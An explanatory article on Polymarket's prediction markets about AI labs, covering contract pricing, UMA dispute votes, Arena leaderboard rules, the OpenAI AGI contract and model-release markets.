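# Polymarket's Prediction Markets on AI Labs, Models and AGI Announcements

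## How an AI contract on Polymarket is traded, settled and disputed

Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where people bet money on events such as elections, ceasefires and product launches. It runs on cryptocurrency, and its contracts pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A small share of them concern artificial intelligence. Some are bets on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Others are on when a lab will release its next model, whether a lab will go public, or whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. News outlets quote the prices as probabilities, and in January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would display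 them in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*.

Polymarket is the name of two exchanges, one international and one for the US. The international exchange is older and carries the vast majority of the trading. A January 2022 consent order barred it from serving American users and required the company to pay $1.4 million for offering unregistered binary options, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Polymarket later paid $112 million for QCEX, an exchange licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and returned to the US in late 2025. Traders had bet on the return, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how they disagreed over whether a soft launch to a few testers in November counted as going "live". By July 2026, Polymarket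 was spending heavily to win over the American public, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026).

### Shares and prices

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of every trade on Polymarket since November 2022, describes how shares are created and paid out. Anyone can swap one USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for one Yes share and one No share. When the market settles, the winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. A pair is therefore worth a dollar whatever happens, and the two prices should add up to about that.

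Traders set the odds on Polymarket through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. If one trader offers 70 cents for a Yes share and another offers 30 cents for a No share, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create one of each and gives each trader the share they bid for. If a Yes holder and a No holder want to sell at those prices, the exchange destroys the two shares and splits the dollar between them. The exchange matches orders off the blockchain, but the blockchain records the price, size and both traders' addresses for every completed trade, so outsiders can check who traded what.

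Buying 100 Yes shares at 70 cents costs $70. If the event happens, the buyer collects $100, a profit of $30; if not, the buyer loses the $70. For a buyer who gives the event a probability p, the expected profit in dollars is 100p − 70, which is zero at p = 0.70. A buyer who believes the chance is 80% expects to make $10, while one who believes it is 60% expects to lose $10 and would do better buying No at 30 cents. The argument for reading a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance rests entirely on these incentives.

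Reading the price as a probability depends on several assumptions, two of which Fan and colleagues state outright: that traders are indifferent to risk, and that money now is worth the same as money later. Neither is quite true. If the contract has a year to run and a savings account pays 5%, the $70 would have grown to $73.50, so the buyer needs a 73.5% chance of winning to match the savings account. A cautious buyer wants more. Fees and the gap between the best buying and selling offers also reduce the return, and in a quiet market one impatient trader can distort the price until others correct it.

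Traders bet on how a contract will settle, which may not match what actually happened. Someone who thinks an event has a 75% chance of happening, and that a true Yes has a 6% chance of settling as No, should pay about 70 cents (0.75 × 0.94) for a Yes share. Other traders can't work out either estimate from the price alone.

Polymarket splits a question like "which company has the best AI model?" into separate Yes/No markets, one per company. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes the software that links these markets. Exactly one of them should settle as Yes, and a holder can at any time convert a No share in one company into Yes shares in all the others. The two positions are equivalent because, provided that a listed company wins, a No share in Google pays out in the same cases as a set of Yes shares in every other company.

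This keeps the sum of the prices close to a dollar. Say three companies trade at 60, 30 and 15 cents, which adds up to $1.05. A trader who buys No on all three pays 40 + 70 + 85 cents, or $1.95. Whichever of the three wins, the No shares on the other two pay $1 each, so the trader collects $2.00 and makes 5 cents. If enough people do this, the sum moves back towards a dollar. The trade loses money if two answers come true, which is why such questions need a tie rule. The opposite trade, buying Yes on every company when the prices add up to less than a dollar, loses money if the winner isn't on the list, and a catch-all answer guards against that.

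"When" questions use another format, the deadline ladder, which is a set of markets that ask the same question with different end dates. Fan and colleagues' main example is "US strikes Iran by...?", which Polymarket listed with 63 deadlines in 2026. On February 21, the contract for February 28 traded at 20 cents, the one for March 31 at 63 cents and the one for December 31 at 75 cents. A strike by February 28 is also a strike by December 31, so a later deadline should never cost less than an earlier one. An earlier deadline cost over two cents more than a later one on only 0.6% of the days the study examined.

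Subtracting the end-of-February price from the end-of-March price gives a 43% chance of a first strike in March. Dividing the end-of-February price by the year-end price gives about a 27% chance that a strike would come by the end of February, if one came that year at all. The same arithmetic works on a series of contracts with different deadlines for a model release, and a headline that quotes only one price leaves out most of this information.

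### From proposal to vote

Each market has resolution rules that define what counts as Yes, set the deadline and often name the source used to decide the outcome. The market's title does not determine the outcome, and Polymarket tells traders in its documentation to read the rules before they trade. The international exchange applies those rules through UMA, a blockchain-based system that treats a proposed outcome as correct unless someone pays to dispute it.

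Once the outcome looks clear, a proposer names the winning side and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, the market settles and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward, which Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2. A proposer who risks $750 to earn $2 must be right 99.7% of the time to break even, so proposing makes sense only when the answer is plain.

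According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose a market's outcome, but this appears out of date or at least incomplete. Yellow reports that UMA restricted proposals to 37 vetted addresses in August 2025. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a July security review of UMA's newer software, describes proposer whitelists, along with bonds and challenge windows that administrators can adjust for each market.

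A disputer must match the proposer's $750 bond. According to UMA's *Setting custom bond and liveness parameters*, a successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375. Disputing therefore pays for anyone at least two-thirds sure of being right. The bond hardly matters to a trader with $50,000 at stake in the result.

The first dispute opens a second round with a new proposal. If nobody disputes that proposal within two hours, the market settles on it. According to OpenZeppelin, token holders still eventually vote on the first disputed proposal, but the result doesn't affect the market, which follows the second round.

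A second dispute sends the question to a vote of UMA token holders, with one vote per token. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate on the chat platform Discord and then about 48 hours for the vote, so a fully disputed market takes four to six days. Trading continues throughout. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the ballot as commit-reveal, meaning that voters first submit a sealed vote and reveal it later. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. This penalty rewards voting with the majority, which favors the truth as long as each voter expects the others to vote for it.

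Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes one such case, a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, he answered "I have", but Chinese state media never confirmed a call that month. On March 29 a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents with no fresh news about the leaders. Polymarket then published a clarification that credible reporting had reached no consensus on whether a call took place. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No.

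So sealed ballots do little when voters announce their choices, and Polymarket still has some influence over the disputes it outsources. According to its documentation, clarifications cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and voters should take them into account. Devor found that in another case the company refunded traders after a vote it considered wrong. Kalshi, its main US rival, makes the final decision on all its markets. Polymarket's US exchange does not use UMA either.

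### Who the voters are

The best-known figures on the voters come from *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published in May by Osipovich and Kessler (2026). They wrote that nothing stops token holders from voting on wagers in which they have a stake. Yellow summarizes the article's analysis of blockchain data. Over the previous year, at least 60% of active voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter stood to gain or lose from the outcome. The ten largest wallets controlled more than half the votes in most disputes. A month later, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

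Devor's separate check for *Barron's* found conflicts of interest far more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets on the outcome, and in every case the vote matched the bet. The gap between 72% and one in five is too large to be chance, even with a sample that small, so the two newsrooms probably linked wallets or defined a stake differently. The perfect match between votes and bets is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a person who sincerely reads the rules as Yes will buy Yes and vote Yes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any of the results.

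In March 2025, a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and Trump settled as Yes although no agreement existed. Yellow reports that one wallet cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" and gave no refunds. UMA later introduced a whitelist that limits who may propose an outcome, but it doesn't restrict who votes.

UMA is meant to be protected from outright capture because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than the attacker could win. In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. The Iran peace market that Dina wrote about had a volume of $345 million. Volume overstates the money at stake, and buying that many tokens would drive up their price, but the cost of an attack still does not look safely higher than the possible winnings. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna,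 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

Polymarket replies that only about 0.2% of its contracts ever reach a UMA vote. This is compatible with the *Journal*'s numbers, which describe what happens within that 0.2%. But Polymarket also lists many short-term contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down, which an automatic price feed settles without a proposal or dispute. If the company includes these in its total, the rate must be higher among contracts that depend on the meaning of a word. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, counted more than 1,150 disputed markets by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

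Chepkova also suggests that Polymarket handed the job to strangers because doing so strengthened its argument that it ran a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, has called the process "messy" and promised fixes.

### The "Architects of AI"

In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI", the people behind AI tools and infrastructure, as its Person of the Year. 404 Media reported that traders who had bet on "AI" lost on both Polymarket and Kalshi. On Polymarket, the "AI" contract fell by 68.5 cents in its last day, according to the market tracker Accrue's *Will Artificial Intelligence be TIME's Person of the Year for 2025?*. Someone who bought the day before paid roughly the price in the worked example above and got nothing back.

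The rules, reproduced in Struct's *Will Elon Musk be TIME's Person of the Year for 2025?*, nearly covered the case. A listed person or thing won if *Time* named it, alone or alongside others, "so long as the term is explicitly named". In the rules' example, "Donald Trump and the MAGA movement" would pay out on Trump, but "The MAGA movement" would not, even with Trump on the cover.

The example fits people such as Elon Musk, who appeared on the cover but were not named in the title. It fits "AI" less well because the title contains the term, which was the bettors' argument. But "AI" in the title only describes the architects, who are the ones being honoured, so the outcome seems right on a plain reading. The price was near 70 cents the day before, which suggests that many traders had been thinking about the cover's theme rather than the title's grammar.

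Press accounts described Polymarket as ruling on the matter. The company did publish a note, quoted in Fast Company's *Kalshi users are in an uproar over their Time 'Person of the Year' bets*, saying that the market was about who *Time* named, not what the cover showed. But under the exchange's procedure, somebody still had to propose the outcome. There is no sign that token holders voted on it. Predictfolio's *What happened on Polymarket last week?* (2025) covers that week's disputes, including a UMA vote on a market about whether Trump had declassified UFO files, where traders proposed Yes twice and disputed it twice, but it mentions no vote on the *Time* markets. Most likely an ordinary proposal, guided by Polymarket's note, settled them.

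The winning answer on Polymarket was the catch-all, "another person/thing". Tangermann's *Please Enjoy Laughing at the Prediction Markets, in Full Meltdown* quotes an angry user who complained that the site had added it late. The complaint is weaker than it sounds, because adding an answer does not change what an "AI" share pays out on. The rules mattered more, since Kalshi paid people who had bet on individual architects and Polymarket did not. Even the user who leaked the cover on Polymarket's Discord hours early reportedly lost money betting on Musk.

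### Where the money goes

AI contracts are a small part of the business. In August 2025, people traded about $20 million in AI markets across all venues. A market on one OpenAI release drew nearly $10 million in December 2025, and the June 2026 market on the best AI model drew about $16 million. The OpenAI AGI market had drawn less than $100,000 by June 2026. For comparison, Accrue counted $55.5 million across the 18 markets for the *Time* question.

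These figures are volumes, the total traded over a market's life. The same share counts again each time someone resells it, so volume is a poor measure of how much money is at stake on a given day. There is also more than one way to value a trade in dollars. If someone buys 1,000 existing Yes shares at 5 cents each, they pay $50. Fan and colleagues count each share at its face value of one dollar, which makes the same trade $1,000. By that method, Polymarket handled about $110 billion between November 2022 and September 2026.

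Counting volume at face value exaggerates how much money was traded on long shots. Accrue shows $10.5 million on LeBron James as Person of the Year, compared with $7.0 million on "AI", and Tangermann took the high figure to mean that much of the money had gone to James. At a tenth of a cent per share, $10.5 million in face value would be about $10,500 in cash. Actual prices varied, but face-value counting would explain much of why James ranked above the favourite.

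Other differences between figures have more mundane causes. 404 Media put the betting on "AI" at more than $6 million, while Accrue, a third-party tracker, lists $7.0 million. A total will be lower if it is taken before trading ends or covers only one answer instead of the whole question. Some of the trading is also fake. Fan and colleagues found that wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth and end up where they started, made up 13.8% of the shares traded in the geopolitical conflict markets they studied. The rate in AI markets may be different.

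None of this changes the ranking much. The monthly leaderboard market attracts at least 160 times as much trading as the market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. The AGI market has so little money in it that one trader with a few thousand dollars could plausibly move its price.

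## What "best AI model" means in the monthly markets

Each month's main market on the best AI model pays out on the company that owns the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* gives the full rule, including which of Arena's display settings to use and how to handle ties. If Arena's site is down at noon, the market stays open until the site comes back. Exam-style benchmarks, sales and expert opinion do not affect the result.

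Polymarket was already using the leaderboard for its monthly question in January 2025, when traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance (Mousterou, 2025).

### From votes to scores

Arena feeds its users' votes into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a score and picks the scores that best explain who beat whom. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer (leaving ties aside) is

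P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%. A 10-point lead raises it to 51.4%, and a 100-point lead raises it to only 64%. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every score would change none of them.

The top models' scores are very close. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505, plus or minus 4, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A 2-point lead means that voters would choose Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 about 50.3% of the time. Assuming the errors are independent, there is only about a 73% chance that Fable 5 would still be ahead if Arena collected unlimited votes. The whole top ten fell within 15 points. Anthropic owned the top three models that week, so a bet on the company was much safer than a bet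 on any one of them.

Arena also ranks the models. It long defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose error ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. The September table numbers the leaders one, two and three even though their ranges overlap, so Arena may since have switched to ordering models by score alone.

Style control is a separate setting that adjusts Arena's scores for length and formatting. People tend to vote for longer answers with headings, lists and bold text, so Arena adds those features to the formula and estimates how much they sway voters. The setting doesn't adjust for tone or flattery, which are harder to measure.

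Arena turns style control on by default, as the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* confirm, but the main monthly market uses the table with style control off. The ranking people see when they open the leaderboard is therefore not the one that decides this market.

### How the rules changed

Through at least February 2026, the markets resolved by Arena score and broke ties alphabetically by company name. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* reproduces the rule's example, in which Google would win a tie with xAI. By June, the rules used rank first, then the score, including decimals the leaderboard does not display, and then alphabetical order. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has the same wording. A parallel June market, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, used the same order with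 style control on.

Suppose three invented companies lead the table, all with error margins of 5 points:

| Company | Displayed score, style control off | Unrounded score, style control off | Score, style control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 1500 | 1499.7 | 1478 |
| Birch | 1500 | 1500.3 | 1481 |
| Cedar | 1496 | 1496.2 | 1490 |

Under the old rule, applied to the displayed scores, Aspen and Birch tie at 1500 and Aspen wins because its name comes first alphabetically. Under the new rule, all three models share first rank because their error ranges overlap, and Birch wins because it has the highest unrounded score. Its lead over Aspen is 0.6 points, which means voters prefer Birch 50.1% of the time. Cedar writes short, plain answers, so it benefits from style control and wins the market that uses it.

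The switch from score to rank has almost no effect on its own. A model drops to second rank only if another model's entire error range lies above its own, which can't happen to the model with the highest score. That model always has first rank, and it also wins any tie on rank. The change to decimals matters more because it stops a company from winning because of its name when scores are close.

Other variants change the question more. One set of contracts pays out if a company reaches first place at any point before the end of 2026, so several companies can win. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* listed individual models instead of companies, with separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at its "max" and "high" settings. Before anyone had traded, the four displayed prices added up to 149%. They were not a forecast, although they looked the same on the page as prices in a busy market.

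### The GPT-5 trade

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against it. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) reports that McCoy saw people misreading a ranking site that appeared to hype GPT-5. He put $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be "Best AI This Month" and cashed out as other bettors came to agree with him. The price had to more than triple to earn him that profit, so he paid at most about 31 cents a share on average, which means traders were giving Google less than a one-in-three chance because they had misread a public web page.

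They most likely misread the style control setting. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research center, reported that GPT-5 had taken first place on the leaderboard across all categories. But Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that Polymarket's contract for that month used the table with style control off. If GPT-5 led the default table and Gemini led the one with style control off, the headlines were correct, but people who traded on them still lost money. This is an inference. McCoy trades on Kalshi, whose contracts have their own rules, and the error could have been something else, such as mistaking a tie for first place for an outright lead.

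The episode counts in the market's favor in one respect, because someone who had read the rules corrected the price within hours. Until then, the price mostly reflected other traders' carelessness, and a reader who took it as news about GPT-5 would have been misled.

### Why bet on a leaderboard

Settling a bet on which AI model is "best" requires a measure, and a public ranking is a sensible choice because anyone can look at the table at noon and see who won. The tie-breaks almost guarantee a single winner, so a proposer can name the outcome the same day and there is rarely anything to dispute. By contrast, the market on whether Trump had talked to Xi needed a vote and a clarification from the company because it depended on what counted as confirmation. A market that repeats every month also builds up a record of prices and outcomes, which a one-off question can't do.

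Arena has advantages over a fixed exam as well. Its users keep typing new prompts, so a company can't train a model on the answers in advance. The votes also come from people using the models for their own purposes.

The rule is still somewhat ambiguous, because the winner is the company that "owns" the top model, and companies build on each other's work. For example, one of the leading entries on LiveBench, a rival benchmark, is a model that the startup Abacus.AI fine-tuned from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. If a model like that reached the top of Arena, people who had bet on either company could dispute which one owned it.

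The top entry can also differ from the best model because of timing. IT之家 notes that a new model needs a certain number of votes before it joins the leaderboard, so a model released on the 30th could be the best in the world and still not win that month's market. Arena also publishes results only for publicly available models, which excludes those the labs use only internally.

### What the ranking measures

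The best-known critique of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues at Cohere Labs, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere. According to a summary by The Decoder, an AI news site, the paper reports that big companies could test many versions of a model on Arena in private and publish only the best one. Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. The paper also reports that Google and OpenAI received 61.4% of the data on users' prompts and votes, and that training on such data improved a model's results on Arena-style tests even when it did slightly worse elsewhere. Arena had withdrawn 205 of 243 models without explanation.

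*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (since renamed Arena), disputes much of this. Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as it has room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine that year. The training experiment used a separate benchmark of 500 questions with an AI judge, so it did not show what would happen with human voters. Arena did promise to mark withdrawn models clearly and, when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

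The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing helps. The critics put the gain at around 100 points for testing ten versions. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. Simple statistics explain most of the gap. Keeping the highest score from 50 equally good models adds, by luck alone, about 2.2 times the typical error of a single measurement. With 3,000 votes that error is around 5 or 6 points, so the gain is close to Arena's figure. For ten versions to gain 100 points, the typical spread between them would have to be about 65 points, far more than chance produces at that number of votes, so the versions would have to really differ in how much people liked them.

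Arena therefore has the stronger argument about luck. But an 11-point effect equals most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026, and over five times the gap between first and second. It could decide a market, at least until the new votes dilute it, even though it barely matters to someone choosing a chatbot.

Arena's answer also doesn't deal with companies that build a model to please Arena's voters. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimized for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did much worse when Arena tested it. Arena generally holds that optimizing for the preferences of millions of people is good. That is a fair defense of a preference ranking, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which model can do the hardest work, since voters can only reward the differences they notice. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla,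 became suspicious when a Gemini model led the leaderboard by a wide margin but did worse than Claude 3.5 in his own use.

According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, and every major lab uses the leaderboard. The companies Arena ranks are the natural customers for this service, though that doesn't show that Arena favors any of them.

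The leader is often different on other measures. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was first on Arena, and traders were almost certain that Anthropic would win the June market. A trader could therefore have lost a bet on OpenAI even if it had the most capable model.

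Kalshi lists a contract on a narrower measure, the average coding score on LiveBench, which periodically rewrites its programming problems to prevent models from memorizing them. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in late August Anthropic led with 85.99 points, OpenAI had four of the top six places, and Google's best model was sixteenth. A panel of eight experts gave OpenAI a 36.7% chance of leading at the end of the year.

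Seven weeks later, Polymarket's market on the best model in October gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. The two forecasts cover different dates and skills, so they don't contradict each other. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) presented the October prices as the market's judgment of each company's strength in AI development. But OpenAI's price meant that traders didn't expect it to top Arena's unadjusted text table on October 31, and would have made no sense as a judgment of how good its technology was.

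### When the table is wrong

Because anonymous users cast the votes, a trader might try to change the ranking instead of predicting it. In 2025, two groups of researchers found in offline simulations that a few hundred to about a thousand votes could move models up or down the leaderboard. Arena has added defenses since then. There is no public evidence that a trader has manipulated Arena to win a bet, although a 2-point lead would be a tempting target.

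A music chart shows what could happen to the bets if somebody succeeded. At the end of June 2026, Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" jumped 70% overnight to first place on Spotify's US chart (CBS News, *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets*, 2026). Kalshi had a market on which artists would have a number one song that month. Spotify then deleted more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song fell to fourth. Kalshi had already paid out by then (Gil, *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, 2026).

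Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the charts, had raised the alarm on the Tuesday and put the odds of a natural jump at 1 in 77 octillion. That figure is valid only if daily changes in streams follow a bell curve, which they don't for hit songs, but Spotify's deletion of the streams shows they were fake. Who bought them is still unknown. Spotify didn't link them to betting, and Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. When Davies complained, Kalshi's head of enforcement suggested that its traders might have been copying Polymarket's, but Davies pointed out that Polymarket's market on that chart didn't list Todd.

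The best-model markets have the same weakness, because Polymarket's rules cover an outage at noon but not a later correction. An undisputed proposal becomes final after two hours. Kalshi's LiveBench contract explicitly excludes any revision made after the deadline. If Arena discovered fake votes the next morning and corrected the ranking, the market would most likely already have paid the people who bet on the wrong model.

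## Markets on AGI declarations, model releases and company events

Leaderboard markets are resolved using a public table, but markets on announcements, releases and stock listings require someone to decide whether what a company said or did meets the rules.

### The AGI contract

Polymarket opened the contract *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) on October 28, 2025. It settles as Yes if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by December 31, 2026 that OpenAI has created an AGI. The main source for settling the contract is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts.

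Yes would therefore win if OpenAI announced that it had created AGI, even if every expert disagreed. No would win if OpenAI built a system that every expert regarded as AGI but didn't announce it. Polymarket's summary of the market describes an independent panel that must verify AGI claims as an obstacle to Yes. But the rules don't mention a panel, so an unverified claim would still be enough for Yes to win.

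Some contracts are based on what models can do. In April 2026, Struct's *Chatgpt Markets* (2026) showed a 37% chance that an OpenAI model would score at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of June. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but the AGI contract defines neither "AGI" nor "official representative". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) grades the AGI contract's rules a C, partly because they allow several sources and don't explain what happens if the sources disagree. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) rates the same contract as low risk, but the rating comes from an automated check of the market's metadata, which wouldn't catch an undefined term.

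An earlier version of the contract had a deadline at the end of 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to rumors with "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). According to Polymarket's summary, OpenAI had still made no official claim in May 2026, so the 2025 version should have paid the No side.

### What the price was made of

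Over the three months to mid-June 2026, the price of the current contract ranged from 10% to 33%. It was 16% on April 27, 14% on May 18 and 12% on June 3. The cause of the 33% peak is unclear. With so little trading, a single buyer may have caused it, rather than news. Orrery counted only $9,100 of open orders in mid-May, and $10 of trading in the previous 24 hours. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists 50 trade entries from that month, most of them for less than $20, and one account appears in 16 of them.

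Part of the Yes price reflects only the interest traders give up while they wait for the market to pay out. At 4% interest, a dollar due in seven months is worth 1 / (1 + 0.04 × 7/12) today, or about 97.7 cents. Even if everyone had known in early June that OpenAI would never make the announcement, a trader who paid 98 cents for a No share would have earned less than a savings account at that rate. Traders would therefore have had no reason to bid No above 97.7 cents, and Yes could have stayed at about 2 cents.

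When a Yes share costs 13 cents, a No share costs 87 cents. Buying No beats the savings account only if a trader puts the chance of an announcement below 11%, and buying Yes does only if they put it above 13.3%. Traders with estimates in between would have no reason to trade. The interest lost while waiting therefore explains about two cents of the 13-cent price, and traders still had to believe the chance of a Yes was about 11%.

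An 11% price may include the chance that an ambiguous remark settles as Yes, as well as the chance of a clear declaration. For example, traders would arrive at 11% if they saw a 5% chance of a clear declaration and a 30% chance of an ambiguous remark that would settle as Yes one time in five (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.11).

A similar contract, in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, had several deadlines. In spring 2026, its prices implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. That works out to about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 through 2029, if no announcement had come before that year. A flat rate is odd if the announcement depends on capability, since models keep getting better. It makes more sense if traders are betting on when an executive will choose to use the word, although prices for later deadlines also reflect having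 money tied up for longer.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's leaders came close to declaring AGI in the summer of 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast in July "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans. A system beyond that point ought to count as AGI. But Altman didn't say that OpenAI had created one, and the rule requires an explicit announcement.

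At a September 3 press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces this account from *The New Stack*.

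There is a decent case for Yes. A company's president speaking about its product at its own briefing is hard to see as anything but an official representative. Some press coverage also treated the remarks as a claim, including *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

No is still the better reading. When a reporter offered Brockman the exact sentence the contract requires, he didn't say yes. His other comment on whether AGI had arrived, quoted in Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), was "I think it might be about this model", which is much weaker than an announcement. *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique* (Rakt, 2026) described the view as Brockman's personal opinion. Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier, if the automated blog post *OpenAI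 Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him correctly. The press was split, so there was no consensus of credible reporting to use instead, which was also the problem in the market on Trump's call with Xi.

OpenAI has reasons to talk loosely about AGI without formally declaring it. Its earlier agreement with Microsoft attached contractual consequences to a declaration, but the companies have since removed those clauses. Polymarket's summary presented the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting business ahead of bold claims. The change could just as well encourage bold claims, because a loose remark no longer risks a dispute with Microsoft. Siegler sees no downside for OpenAI in using the term "AGI" as marketing. The phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" gets most of the publicity of a formal declaration and is almost impossible to prove false. A formal declaration is riskier, especially for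 a company that may go public, because investors can sue over misleading statements.

### Claude 5, Mythos and GPT-6

In June 2026, traders could bet on whether Anthropic would release "Claude 5" by June 30, and on whether it would release "a Claude Mythos model" by each of several deadlines. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which matches neither name exactly. Struct shows Yes at 100% for "Claude 5" and for all five Mythos deadlines it lists, the earliest of which was June 9. Most likely, the one release satisfied both, with "Claude 5" meaning the next generation of models and "Mythos" meaning a class of models that included Fable.

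If so, these markets were resolved less literally than the one on *Time*'s Person of the Year, because Mythos shares apparently won even though the product's name didn't include "Mythos". A trader who had learned from the *Time* market to read names literally would have bet the wrong way on about $4 million worth of Mythos markets.

The word "released" can be as ambiguous as a name. In April, traders gave GPT-6 an 86% chance of release by the end of 2026. Hermes describes the September launch of GPT-6 Astra as a limited preview for trusted partners, and Rakt reported that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get the model a few days later. A contract with a September 3 deadline could have led to the same argument as Polymarket's own soft launch in the US, but the few days between the preview and wider access hardly mattered for a year-end deadline.

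### What would count as a pause

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) treated this as a warning for chipmakers and data centers, arguing that a pause of any length would hit them first. The article doesn't give the market's resolution rules, so the 40% is hard to interpret. A pause could mean stopping all training, which would clearly be bad for chipmakers, but it could also mean interrupting one large run, promising not to start another, or announcing any of these before doing it, and the effect on chipmakers would then be less clear.

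On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next AI model. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026) reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January at the earliest instead of November, and that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for certain purposes. Amodei wrote in his essay that smaller-scale research would continue.

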